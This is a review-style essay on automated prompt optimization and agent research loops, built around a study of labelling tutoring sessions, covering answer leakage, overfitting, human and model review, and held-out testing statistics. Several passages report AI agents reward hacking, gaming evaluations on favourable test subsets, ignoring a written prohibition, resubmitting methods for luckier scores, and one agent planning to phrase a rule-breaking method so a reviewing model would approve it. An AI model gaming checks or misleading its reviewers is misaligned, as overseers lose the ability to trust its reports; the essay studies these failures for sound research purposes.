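Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, warn that "prompt optimizers leak by default". They tested how well language models detect made-up citations, and used GEPA to improve the prompt of a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model that rewrites the prompt reads feedback on individual failures, so it can easily copy details from them into the prompt. To prevent this, they told it to describe failures only in general terms and not to copy authors' names, titles, citation keys or statistics about the data.

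They scored the prompts by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of made-up citations the model caught and the share of real ones it accepted. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.700 to 0.800 on the entries used for tuning and from 0.702 to 0.761 on held-out entries. About 40% of the gain therefore didn't carry over even with the ban, which stops literal copying but not rules that happen to suit the tuning entries. They didn't run a comparison without the ban, so how much it helped is unknown.

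The ban on statistics matters because telling the classifier that four fifths of sessions are Engage will make it lean towards Engage whenever it is unsure. That raises κ on the development set but produces wrong labels in a course where more students demand answers. All three agents in the tutoring study wrote a rule that makes Engage the default, and this rule may raise κ partly in the same way.

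Two other projects looked for leaked answers directly. In *AgentGrad* (2026), a language model checked the feedback that an optimizer used to improve its prompts. It found parts of the correct answer in 11.5% of the comments on individual examples, but in none of the general advice the optimizer drew from them. But 3 of the 48 final prompts still contained details of particular examples, possibly because the optimizer's input also included worked examples. These results support Kim and colleagues' instruction to generalise first, though they also show that generalising doesn't always keep such details out of the final prompt.

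*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a system that writes guidelines for another model, which then writes the prompts. Without a constraint, the system drifted towards guidelines that led to the correct answer appearing in the prompt. It never explicitly told the other model to copy the answer, but it favoured guidelines under which the answer had appeared by accident, because those scored well. An automatic check caught the obvious leaks but could miss prompts that narrowed down the possible answers without stating the right one.

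A shortcut in a prompt is written in English, so a reviewer may be able to spot it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran the prompt optimizer GEPA on tasks with faulty scores. In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded the model for choosing it. Optimized prompts that led to frequent reward hacking usually described the trick in plain words. Deleting those passages reduced the hacking and improved performance on the real task.

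These conditions were favourable because most of the runs explicitly asked the optimizer to look for exploits, which makes the prompt more likely to describe the exploit plainly. The model that deleted the passages was also told which exploit to remove. In rare cases, a prompt caused hacking indirectly, without describing it.

Copied text is easier to find than a disguised exploit. A short script can list every run of five or more words that a prompt shares with a development session. Some matches will be examples that the researcher wants to keep. The sessions they come from should be excluded from κ, because the prompt already contains their answers.

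## What a researcher's review catches

A search for shared phrases can find text that an agent copied from the development set, but it can't find a general rule that misreads what students mean. For that, someone has to read the edit. A review of one proposed change to a labelling prompt can go like this:

1. Read the old and new wording side by side, then the agent's reason for the change.
2. Find the passage in the codebook that supports the new wording.
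3. Run the classifier with the new wording and read the items whose labels change, including those that were right before.
4. Invent an item that the new rule would get wrong, and run the classifier on it.
5. Accept the change, amend it or refuse it, and write down why.

Late in Experiment 1 of the tutoring study, Claude Code worked on how to classify students who ask "Is the answer 42?" Chen and colleagues regard this as a request for the answer that looks like a request for clarification. Suppose the agent proposes the rule "A student who asks whether a particular answer is correct is Answer-Seeking". The codebook partly supports this, because Answer-Seeking includes attempts to extract a solution through indirect questioning. But it also treats clarifying questions as a sign of Help-Seeking, and the rule would misclassify a student who has done the work and wants to check it, such as one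 who writes "I counted 84 ordered pairs and halved that. Is the answer 42?" The reviewer could limit the rule to students who offer an answer without any working, and then run the classifier again.

In the tutoring loop, the researcher approves an edit before the classifier runs, whereas step 3 runs the classifier first. This requires an extra pass only when the reviewer amends or refuses the edit, since an accepted edit needs that pass anyway. It is best to read the changed labels before the new κ, because a reviewer who knows that the score rose has less reason to look for a fault.

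The tutoring researchers spent 5 to 15 minutes reviewing each version. That is enough time to read a few lines of new wording and several short sessions. If an edit changes thirty labels, the reviewer can ask the agent to split it into smaller edits.

### Did review stop unsound rules?

Chen and colleagues credit their success partly to human oversight that caught "theoretically unsound proposals", which they say they occasionally vetoed. But they don't report how many they vetoed, describe any of them, or compare runs with and without review.

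Their published evidence suggests the opposite. A drop in κ exposed three harmful edits. The team withdrew the rule about the word "prove" from the prompt after κ fell. In Experiments 3 and 4, Codex noticed the drop after two other edits and repaired them itself, though it isn't clear whether a researcher had approved those two.

This may partly reflect which edits get reported. A bad edit that a reviewer rejects never reaches the classifier, so it causes no drop in κ to write about, and the researchers may have stopped several worse rules. Still, a review for theoretical soundness should have stopped the "prove" rule, since one invented example would have exposed its flaw.

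Experiment 2 is not a clear comparison because the paper is unclear about how much review took place. Each agent had instructions to run the whole cycle, and the agents "worked independently". But Chen and colleagues also report researcher oversight across all three agents and call it essential. Even if these agents had no reviewer, their higher scores wouldn't show that review is useless, because the agents also started from a different prompt.

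Review is most valuable for catching edits that raise κ for a bad reason, which can't be identified from the score alone. A team can test whether its review catches them by logging every proposal and decision, then later running the refused edits in a separate copy of the project. For any refused edit that lowers κ, the score would have been enough to reject it without review. If the edit raises κ, a coder who hasn't read the agent's reason can check whether the changed labels are right. Measuring the full effect of review would take several runs with it and several without.

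### Metric fixation at Amazon

The fullest account of people correcting an agent's direction comes from Amazon. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks, using loops like Karpathy's on two parts of a book recommendation system.

System A places every book in a space of 128 dimensions, so that books bought by the same customers end up close together. Its score, Recall@6, measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books nearest to one they already bought. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours. Engineers working by hand had reached 3.79% after four weeks. The agents' best version reached 6.90% on the most favourable of 11 test dates and averaged 6.18%.

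System B gives each book a short sequence of codes, rather like a shelf mark in a library. The codes come from a codebook, which here means a numbered list of reference points and has nothing to do with written definitions for coders. A program finds the reference point closest to the book's position, records its number, subtracts it, and repeats the process with what is left. Books with the same first code form a broad cluster, and those that also share a second code form a narrower cluster inside it. The score was

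weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities between books in the same cluster at the first three levels.

The agent found that it could raise weighted coherence by enlarging the codebook. With more reference points, the clusters become smaller and the books in each are more alike. If coherence at L2 and L3 rises from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, weighted coherence rises by 0.15 even though the broad clusters haven't changed. At Amazon, the deeper levels broke up into single-book clusters, which are useless for browsing.

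Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation. The agent improved the score it had without checking whether it was the right one. It had not seen any hidden answers or broken any rule, so an audit for cheating would have found nothing. A person had to look at the clusters to see that they were unusable.

The team then restricted the number of levels, added a measure of usability, and explained in the agent's instructions why each measure mattered. It wanted clusters that were coherent, mostly kept to one genre, and had a reasonable median size. None of the 15 runs met all three criteria. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between the criteria is structural, so tuning would not remove it.

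That is plausible, but 0 of 15 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The team introduced the genre measure only in the second of four phases, so the earlier runs weren't designed to meet it, and the paper doesn't give the thresholds. The result was still useful because it led a researcher to fix the clusters with a separate program that runs after the model. The agent couldn't have tried this because it could only change the model's settings and architecture.

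| Phase of System B | Who set the direction | Best weighted coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Engineers, by hand | 0.348 |
| 1 | Agent: new architecture | 0.691 |
| 2 | People: more books, genre measure | 0.692 |
| 3 | People: use only the books' content | 0.633 |
| 4 | People: combine content with customer behaviour | 0.735 |

The agent's first phase accounts for 89% of the total gain, but some of that may come from the same trick, since a larger codebook was one of the agent's discoveries in that phase. People's changes of direction did not always help. Phase 3 lowered the score, partly because the agent could no longer recover it with a larger codebook under the genre measure. Phase 4 produced the best result.

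The other four failure modes appeared in both systems:

- Infrastructure failures. In one run of System B, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the scoring program couldn't finish a larger batch within ten minutes. All eleven came in a row, and then a person stepped in.
- Forgetting. The agent tested 100 passes over the training data at least six times, although its instructions stated that this had failed and told it not to try again.
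- Stagnation. One run spent five experiments in a row on the same architecture, with changes in coherence of no more than 0.008 either way.
- Ignoring the cost of an experiment. The agent treated a 15-hour run as no more consequential than a 30-minute one.

An agent may forget that the reviewer refused a rule and propose it again ten versions later, in different words and with a new reason. A file of refused edits helps, but the reviewer should read it as well as the agent, since Amazon's agent ignored a written prohibition.

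The agents did sometimes consider more than the score. Only about 17% of the books in System A had the purchase data needed to place them, and the engineers' version left out the rest. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed this and, without being asked, added a way to place the other books from their text alone. Chandran and colleagues think it did so because it could see statistics about coverage. A labelling project can easily provide similar statistics by printing the share of unlabelled sessions assigned to each category beside κ. If a new rule raises Engage's share from 75% to 90%, the agent or the reviewer may investigate why.

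### Can another model do the review?

In System A, Amazon automated part of the reviewer's job. When the best score had improved by less than 8% over five experiments, a second model, the Criticizer, read the history and suggested a new direction in a few sentences. In its most successful message, it attributed the problem to the input data and told the agent to describe each book by the other books people bought with it. Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in the next three experiments.

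It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the critic. A single agent that could rewrite the training code had stalled at 4.17%. The system reached 5.48% after the team added a model that repairs code, and 6.90% after they added the critic. But each stage also built on all the experiments before it, and Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no controlled comparison. The critic was also a larger model (Claude Opus 4.6) than the agent writing the code (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Opus might have produced the same idea without a critic if it had been writing the code.

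The evidence is more direct for the code-repairing model, which reads each script before it runs. On its first use, the model fixed 14 bugs, including one that would have left seven of eight processors idle for more than ten hours.

Other results suggest that models are good at looking for definite faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports results for an automated auditor that searches tests of AI agents for errors. On one test, where experts had found 24 faults, the auditor exactly identified 17 to 20, depending on which model judged the match, and at least partly identified 23 or 24. These figures don't show how many of its other findings were false alarms.

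*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes using models to look for cheating. In a pilot study, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 scientific tasks, for example by reporting results only on a favourable part of the test set. Auditing models from three companies flagged every known case. But somebody had already found these cases, so the result is weak evidence that the models would catch subtler cheating.

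Judging whether an idea is good seems to be harder. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give about 50%, and with so few pairs, 60% is only weak evidence that the model did better than that. A model that guessed would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, and this was the best of several models.

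A model used as a reviewer may approve almost everything. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, judged whether research proposals were sound. With a standard prompt, it approved all the sound proposals but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A harsher prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then rejected 25.6% of the sound proposals. With sound and unsound proposals weighted equally, its accuracy rose from 53% to 65%. Anyone using a model this way should therefore test it on edits known to be bad and on some known to be good.

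*LigBench* (2026) reports a more favourable result. On 100 random pairs of research ideas, a model's preferences agreed substantially with those of several PhD-level AI researchers, especially on how much each idea would contribute. This doesn't necessarily contradict TASTE, because random pairs may include many easy choices. Choosing between two wordings of a rule for Escalate is probably closer to a hard choice.

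### What agents do with criticism

A correct review is useful only if the agent acts on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 in credits for using language models. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both of which meant rejection.

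The agents sent their drafts to three external AI reviewing tools and to a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. In fifteen rounds, this separate agent never recommended acceptance, and it warned the agents about many of the faults that the human experts later found. For example, one expert complained that the personality traits in the first paper looked hand-picked, and the AI review had already called them hand-picked.

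The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats. They narrowed their claims until they could call the paper honest, but kept the same weak data and methods. The reviews had listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, nearly all the same problems appeared.

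Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The human graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own answers to the same questions.

If a reviewer tells an agent that a rule in its labelling prompt is too broad, the agent might add "in most cases" and keep the rule. The reviewer should therefore name the one fault that blocks the edit and give an example that the next version must label correctly. The agent shouldn't be able to choose among reviewers or decide that it has answered the objection.

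### Reasons that sound right

Every edit in the tutoring study came with a reason, which makes review faster but may also make a bad edit easier to accept. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated safety research could produce compelling work with critical errors that both people and agents miss. They are discussing much harder research than the tutoring study, and they don't measure how often this happens.

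An agent's stated reasons don't always match what it does, so reading only its notes can mislead a reviewer. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent worked to improve an unusual image-recognition model over about ten weeks and a hundred experiments. Near the end, it repeatedly wrote that it should move to a fundamentally different design, then proposed another small variation on the current one.

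An agent may also tailor its stated reasons to the reviewer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods, and another model had to approve each one before it ran. One agent planned to break the rules by using training data that closely imitated a test. It planned to vary the phrasing and "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". A model later found eight methods in which agents had tried to mislead the reviewer in this way.

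These cases don't show how often a human reviewer accepts a bad edit because the agent's reason for it is well written. A team could measure this by giving two groups of reviewers the same edits, some good and some bad, and showing the agent's reasons to only one group. Until someone does, it is sensible for reviewers to read the new wording and the changed labels before the reason.

Requiring stricter justification for hypotheses may also help. After 42 experiments, when progress had almost stopped, Safdar and Saadeldin began requiring their agent to cite a published result for each hypothesis or state that the idea was its own extrapolation.

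| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that changed the model's code, not just its settings | 2 of 42 (5%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Different papers cited | 0 | At least 24 |
| Hypotheses that improved the model | 36% | 38% |

The agent's proposals clearly changed, but at the same time the researchers also gave it access to the scientific literature, authorised it to change the code, and encouraged it to try new mechanisms. An agent that can't search for papers has little to cite, and the new permission alone could explain much of the rise in code changes. The success rate hardly changed overall, although it had fallen to 21% in the 29 experiments just before the change.

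In a labelling project, the agent could be asked to support each new rule by quoting the codebook sentence it applies, or else to declare the rule its own inference. The reason for the "prove" rule, that proofs require understanding, appears nowhere in the published category definitions, so the agent would have had to declare that rule an inference. The reviewer shouldn't refuse all such rules, because the confusion rule might have been one of them, but should spend more of the fifteen minutes on them than on rules that restate the codebook. The reviewer must also check that each quoted sentence supports its rule.

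### When agents need less direction

When there is a good way to measure progress on a problem, agents may do well with little human guidance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten faults in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. The agents tried to reduce each fault on three to five public tests but never saw the held-out test. For comparison, 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea.

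On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison is uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because each researcher's idea was not revised after testing, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On three of the faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

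In a second, more informative comparison, agents in 30 new runs started from one of the human ideas, which they could abandon after a fair try. In another 30 runs, agents chose their own starting point. The two groups reached similar scores. It seems to matter little who picks the first method if an agent can try many and measure each one well.

Before these runs, people still had to choose and validate the tests, set the rules, and keep the held-out data where the agents couldn't reach it. The score was also hard to game. For each test, the team calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed, then took the geometric mean across tests. A method that closes 40% of the gap on two tests and none on the third gets (0.4 × 0.4 × 0)^(1/3) = 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.27. A labelling loop could use a milder rule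 and reject any edit that lowers κ on any dimension by more than one or two changed labels would.

Models did the routine reviewing. Before each run, the agent wrote a description of its method. One model checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the description matched the code. If the agent then changed the code, it needed approval again. After the runs, models flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault. The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the models may have missed some cases.

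Eighty tutoring sessions with debatable labels are a much poorer measure than several independent tests. The result supports improving the measurements more strongly than it supports dropping review from a project like the tutoring study.

Standing instructions can also replace some supervision. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 12 hours to improve scientific models without human help. They repeated the runs with three sets of written instructions, on finding ideas, managing experiments, and checking progress once an hour. One of the hourly questions asked whether the agent was designing creative experiments or just adjusting settings. With the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. The researchers did not test the three sets separately in this comparison, so the hourly questions may have contributed little. In BaitBench,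 asking agents to judge the validity of every experiment did not reduce reward hacking. Asking itself questions may widen an agent's search without making it more careful about shortcuts.

### How much human involvement works best?

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares seven levels of human involvement in a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. The levels range from the system running alone to a person approving every stage. A targeted mode brings in a person at six points, including the choice of hypothesis, the design of the experiment and the writing of the paper. Of the other four modes, one stops at three fixed checkpoints, one at the boundaries between phases, one only before the experiments and one only after them. A paper counts as accepted if it scores at least 5 out of 10.

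| Human involvement | Papers accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Six chosen points | 87.5% |
| Approval of every stage | 50% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted help consistently beats both no involvement and full approval, but their sample is small. They describe a test on ten topics, but 87.5% of ten papers isn't a whole number. The percentages fit eight papers per mode, with two accepted under no involvement, seven under targeted help and four under full approval. If that is right, a gap as large as the one between targeted help and full approval would arise by chance about 28% of the time, compared with about 4% for the gap between targeted help and no involvement. So some human involvement probably helped, but the evidence that approving every stage is worse than helping at six points is weak.

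In the targeted mode, people helped develop the hypotheses and write the papers besides reviewing, so the higher scores partly reflect their own work. In the tutoring loop, the reviewer only approves or rejects what the agent has written, which may help less.

The system can also estimate its uncertainty at each stage and pause for the researcher when this passes a threshold. The threshold falls for stages where the researcher has often overruled the system. A labelling loop could use a simpler rule and send the researcher any edit that changes a category's definition or more than five labels. The researcher could use a log of past refusals to check whether five is the right number.

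## Testing on unseen data and deciding when to stop

Even if a reviewer has a good reason to approve every edit, the final prompt may work only on the sessions the agent studied, so the researcher has to test it on sessions the agent never saw. Chen and colleagues did this with four-fold cross-validation. They divided the 80 labelled sessions into four groups of 20, called folds, each with a similar mix of student intents. An agent developed a prompt on three folds (60 sessions) over about ten versions, and the team scored the result on the fourth. The agent then started again with a different fold held out, until each fold had been used once for testing.

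| Agent | Fold 0 | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Best score on the 80 development sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Claude Code | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Gemini | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

All three agents improved on the minimal starting prompt, which scored about 0.70 on held-out sessions. But their scores on those sessions were lower than on the development set, by 0.15 for Codex and Claude Code and by 0.21 for Gemini.

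These drops compare different prompts, because each agent wrote a new one for every fold. None of the twelve is the v7 prompt that Codex used to reach 0.93. The 0.78 therefore estimates how well Codex's prompts do on new sessions when Codex has had 60 sessions to learn from. The v7 prompt might do a little better, because Codex had 80, but nobody tested it on new sessions.

The held-out folds may also not have been entirely unseen. The team had already studied all 80 sessions in Experiment 1 and found the confusion rule there. If the agents' codebook included that rule, the codebook was based partly on the test sessions. An agent that saves notes between runs could cause a similar leak, since each test fold is development data in the other three rounds. Either problem would make the held-out scores too high.

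### Does the best agent match the human coders?

In their March abstract, Chen and colleagues write that the best agent reached 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.08, matching human agreement of 0.78. However, 0.08 is Claude Code's standard deviation, while Codex's is 0.12. The human figure of 0.78 is for student intent, and overall human agreement is 0.89. In the June version, they correct both points and say that the best result remains below human agreement.

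Even the corrected comparison depends on how the team calculated the held-out scores. If they pooled the labels from all three dimensions into one list, as the development scores suggest, a score of 0.78 means about 17% of the labels were wrong, while the human coders disagreed with each other on only about 9%. The κ values for the three separate dimensions would then average about 0.50, far below the coders' 0.74.

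But the same calculation gives the starting prompt an average of only 0.31, which is hard to believe because its κ for follow-up type alone was 0.45 to 0.55 on the development set. If the held-out 0.78 is instead a plain average of the three dimensions, the human figure to compare it with is 0.74, and Codex scores slightly higher. The published files are not enough to determine which calculation was used, because they lack the held-out scores for each dimension and full records of the folds. Chen and colleagues advise others to save both.

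The choice of baseline matters as much. Codex's gain of 0.08 is measured against a deliberately minimal prompt. In Experiment 1, the first prompt was the codebook's definitions, and it scored 0.77 before Claude Code edited it. Nobody had tuned that prompt to the 80 sessions, so its score isn't inflated the way the agents' development scores are. Taken at face value, Codex's prompt scored 0.01 higher than the codebook's definitions, and the other two agents' prompts scored lower than the definitions.

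The scores may not be directly comparable, since the team seems to have calculated the overall score differently in Experiment 1. Running the codebook prompt on the same four folds would give a fair comparison and take only one pass over the 80 sessions.

### How uncertain is the held-out score?

The standard error of Codex's mean over the four folds is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of folds, or 0.12 / √4 = 0.06. With only four values, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, instead of the usual 1.96. It therefore runs from 0.59 to 0.97, which includes both the 0.70 baseline and the human result of 0.89. The interval is approximate because the folds are not independent, since any two of the development sets share 40 of their 60 sessions.

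Codex's improvement over the baseline could still be more certain than this, because some of the variation arises from some folds having easier sessions than others. All three agents did best on fold 2, probably because its sessions were easier. A paired test removes this variation by subtracting the baseline's score on each fold from the agent's score on the same fold. The table shows two invented sets of baseline scores, both averaging 0.70.

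| | Fold 0 | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Codex's mean gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline finds the same folds hard as Codex | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Baseline does equally well on every fold | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.27 |

The gain is clear in the first case but could easily be luck in the second. Chen and colleagues report only that the baseline was about 0.70, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

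The ranking of the agents is also uncertain. Assuming all the agents used the same folds, Codex beat Claude Code on three but lost the fourth by 0.20. Its average lead is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into such differences.

A researcher can also estimate the uncertainty of κ on one dimension without any folds. If chance agreement is treated as known, the standard error is roughly

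√(p_o × (1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

where n is the number of sessions. Suppose the classifier and the gold labels agree on 86% of sessions and chance agreement is 40%, so that κ is 0.77. With 80 sessions, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 80) / 0.6, or about 0.065. With 20 sessions, it is about 0.13.

The 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 0.89 for 80 sessions. For 20 sessions it runs from 0.51 to just above 1, an impossible value, so the formula is unreliable with so few sessions. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024) reports a similar problem in simulations comparing two weighted κ values, where the intervals could fail with samples of 25 to 50. Halving the standard error takes four times as many sessions, so reducing it from 0.065 to 0.03 would take more than 320.

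### Why the best version looks better than it is

If an agent writes ten equally good versions of a prompt, their scores will still differ by chance, and the researcher will pick the version with the highest score. If the errors in the ten scores are independent, that score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 0.065 and a true κ of 0.77, the chosen prompt will appear to score about 0.87.

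The real inflation is smaller, because all the versions label the same sessions and an unusually hard session lowers all their scores. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is

1.54 × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

With ρ = 0.75, the inflation is 0.05 instead of 0.10. It grows slowly with the number of versions, as the factor of 1.54 rises to 1.87 for twenty versions and 2.25 for fifty. The inflation occurs even if the agent never reads an error, and rules written to fix particular sessions add to it.

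The same reasoning applies to the decline in Codex's score after v7:

| Version | Overall κ | Intent | Topic | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v7 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| v8 (more rules, based on v7's errors) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| v9 (some of those rules removed) | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| v10 (further refinements) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that continued iteration can make a prompt worse. That is plausible, and other studies of prompt editing have found edits that broke more answers than they fixed, but the fall from 0.93 to 0.91 could be chance. If the team pooled the labels, it amounts to about four labels out of 240. If v7 and v10 were equally good in general, each label that changed between right and wrong would be equally likely to change in either direction. Even if v10 broke four labels and fixed none, four changes would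 all go the same way one time in eight. Codex's v7 also had the joint highest score of eleven versions, so later versions would tend to score lower even if they were just as good.

Overfitting raises the development score, so the decline after v7 is not a sign of it, and it could have begun long before v7. A team can check by saving every version and scoring them all on held-out sessions after it has chosen one. If the held-out score peaks at v4 and the development score at v7, the changes in v5 through v7 only fitted the development set.

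### When should the loop stop?

In March, Chen and colleagues suggested stopping the loop when κ changes by less than 0.02 twice in a row. A single session can change κ by more than that on one dimension, but a change that large in the pooled overall score takes about four labels, so the same threshold stops the loop much more readily there.

A flat score also doesn't prove that the agent has nothing left to find. In Experiment 1, overall κ ended only 0.01 above its starting value, yet the confusion rule added in v8 considerably improved results on follow-up type. A stopping rule based only on overall κ could have ended the run before v8.

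Chen and colleagues also suggest stopping when the remaining disagreements are mostly ambiguous cases. This is better advice because it takes into account why the classifier is still wrong. The coders' original labels help here, since they show which sessions the coders disagreed on too. Also setting a fixed number of versions, such as ten, prevents the researcher from stopping at whichever version happens to score well. After the tenth version, the researcher reads the remaining errors and pays for more versions only if several errors share a cause that a clearer rule could fix.

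In June, Chen and colleagues recommended using held-out data to select the best version instead of assuming that the latest is best. This is sound as long as the team keeps other labeled examples for reporting the final score.

### How much of a gain carries over?

Three other studies from 2026 show how far gains shrink on new data, and why. In the broadest, *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models on tasks in law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. Over 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on validation items and 5.2 on test items, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. Of the 12 prompts that improved in validation, nine also improved in the test, and the other three each got one fewer test item right.

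Averages like these don't show how many answers a new prompt changes. Mitra and Mahmud counted how many test items each prompt fixed and how many it broke. The last column below gives the outcome of McNemar's test, the coin-toss reasoning from v7 and v10, for four of their results.

| Task and model | Validation gain (points) | Test items fixed | Test items broken | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the prompts are equally good |
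|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | 23.3 | 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 14.3 | 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 20.0 | 7 | 6 | 100% |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 8 | 9 | 100% |

The hearsay task most resembles the tutoring study, because the model has to decide whether a statement fits a written legal definition. GPT-5 replaced a one-line instruction with a six-step decision procedure, similar to the ordered rules Codex wrote. The new prompt raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 96% on 25 validation items but only from 71% to 73% (35 to 36 correct) on 49 test items, so a researcher who looked only at the validation score would have overestimated the improvement.

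Selection can't fully explain why the gains shrank in this study. Eight of the 17 runs kept the last version, and their average gain fell from 7.8 points to 3.4. For the nine that chose the version with the best validation score, the average gain fell only from 8.0 to 6.7. The two groups mostly used different models, so this doesn't show that selecting by validation score is harmless. GPT-5 also read the validation items from the second round onward, which could have inflated the validation gains in both groups.

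In an earlier test on hearsay, Mitra and Mahmud measured how much seeing the test items can affect the score. The number correct rose from 44 to 47 when they withheld the 64 test items, and from 44 to 61 when they gave GPT-5 those items as feedback.

Some changes in results come from the model rather than the prompt. Rerunning an unchanged prompt changed the result on one of 42 instruction-following items, even at temperature 0. In the same study, an edited prompt changed the results on ten items, so the edit probably caused most of those changes.

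In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, by contrast, selection probably explains most of the drop between validation and test gains. The optimizer, GEPA, tuned an agent that writes reports with citations, and kept the prompt that scored best on 24 validation tasks. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on those tasks and by 0.079 on 500 test tasks about other topics (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Two further runs also produced clear test gains, of 0.130 and 0.112, but the difference between validation and test gains varied from 0.03 to 0.16.

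Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorised answers. On the training questions those answers came from, it beat the original prompt by only 0.090, about as much as on new topics, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the larger gain on the validation set. The paper attributes the rest of that gain to choosing the best candidate on a small, noisy set.

The numbers are consistent with this explanation. The changes on individual test tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. Choosing the best of six equally good rewrites could add as much as 0.08, and luck could account for the remaining 0.04. The paper didn't repeat the search with a larger validation set, which would have tested the explanation directly. Two longer, later prompts scored 0.805 and 0.840, compared with 0.874 for the winner. The paper takes these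 lower scores as evidence that the added text did harm, but with 24 tasks they could also be luck.

A development set of 24 examples can also fail to distinguish a good prompt from a bad one. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tuned the prompts of three GPT-5.5 agents that jointly judge whether a text supports a claim. Two of the tuned configurations each got 16 of the 24 development examples right, while the original got 15. On 120 held-out examples, one tuned configuration got 71 right and the other 61, while the original got 64. The development scores gave no basis for choosing between the configuration that improved on the original and the one that did slightly worse.

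The better configuration fixed seven held-out examples and broke none, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time if it were no better than the original. But Ji had tried seven alternatives, and correcting for that raises the figure to about 11%. Repeated runs of the original also varied by 3.3 points, more than half the apparent gain of 5.8 points. In a second test of 120 examples, the same configuration gained 5.0 points. If those examples were new, this is the better evidence, because it tested only one configuration and so needs no correction.

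The tutoring agents kept a smaller share of their gains on unseen data than most of the prompts in these studies did. Codex gained about 0.23 on the development set and 0.08 on held-out folds, about a third as much. This is unsurprising because Codex read the errors on the same sessions used to compute its development score, whereas GEPA never read the validation tasks used to choose its prompt.

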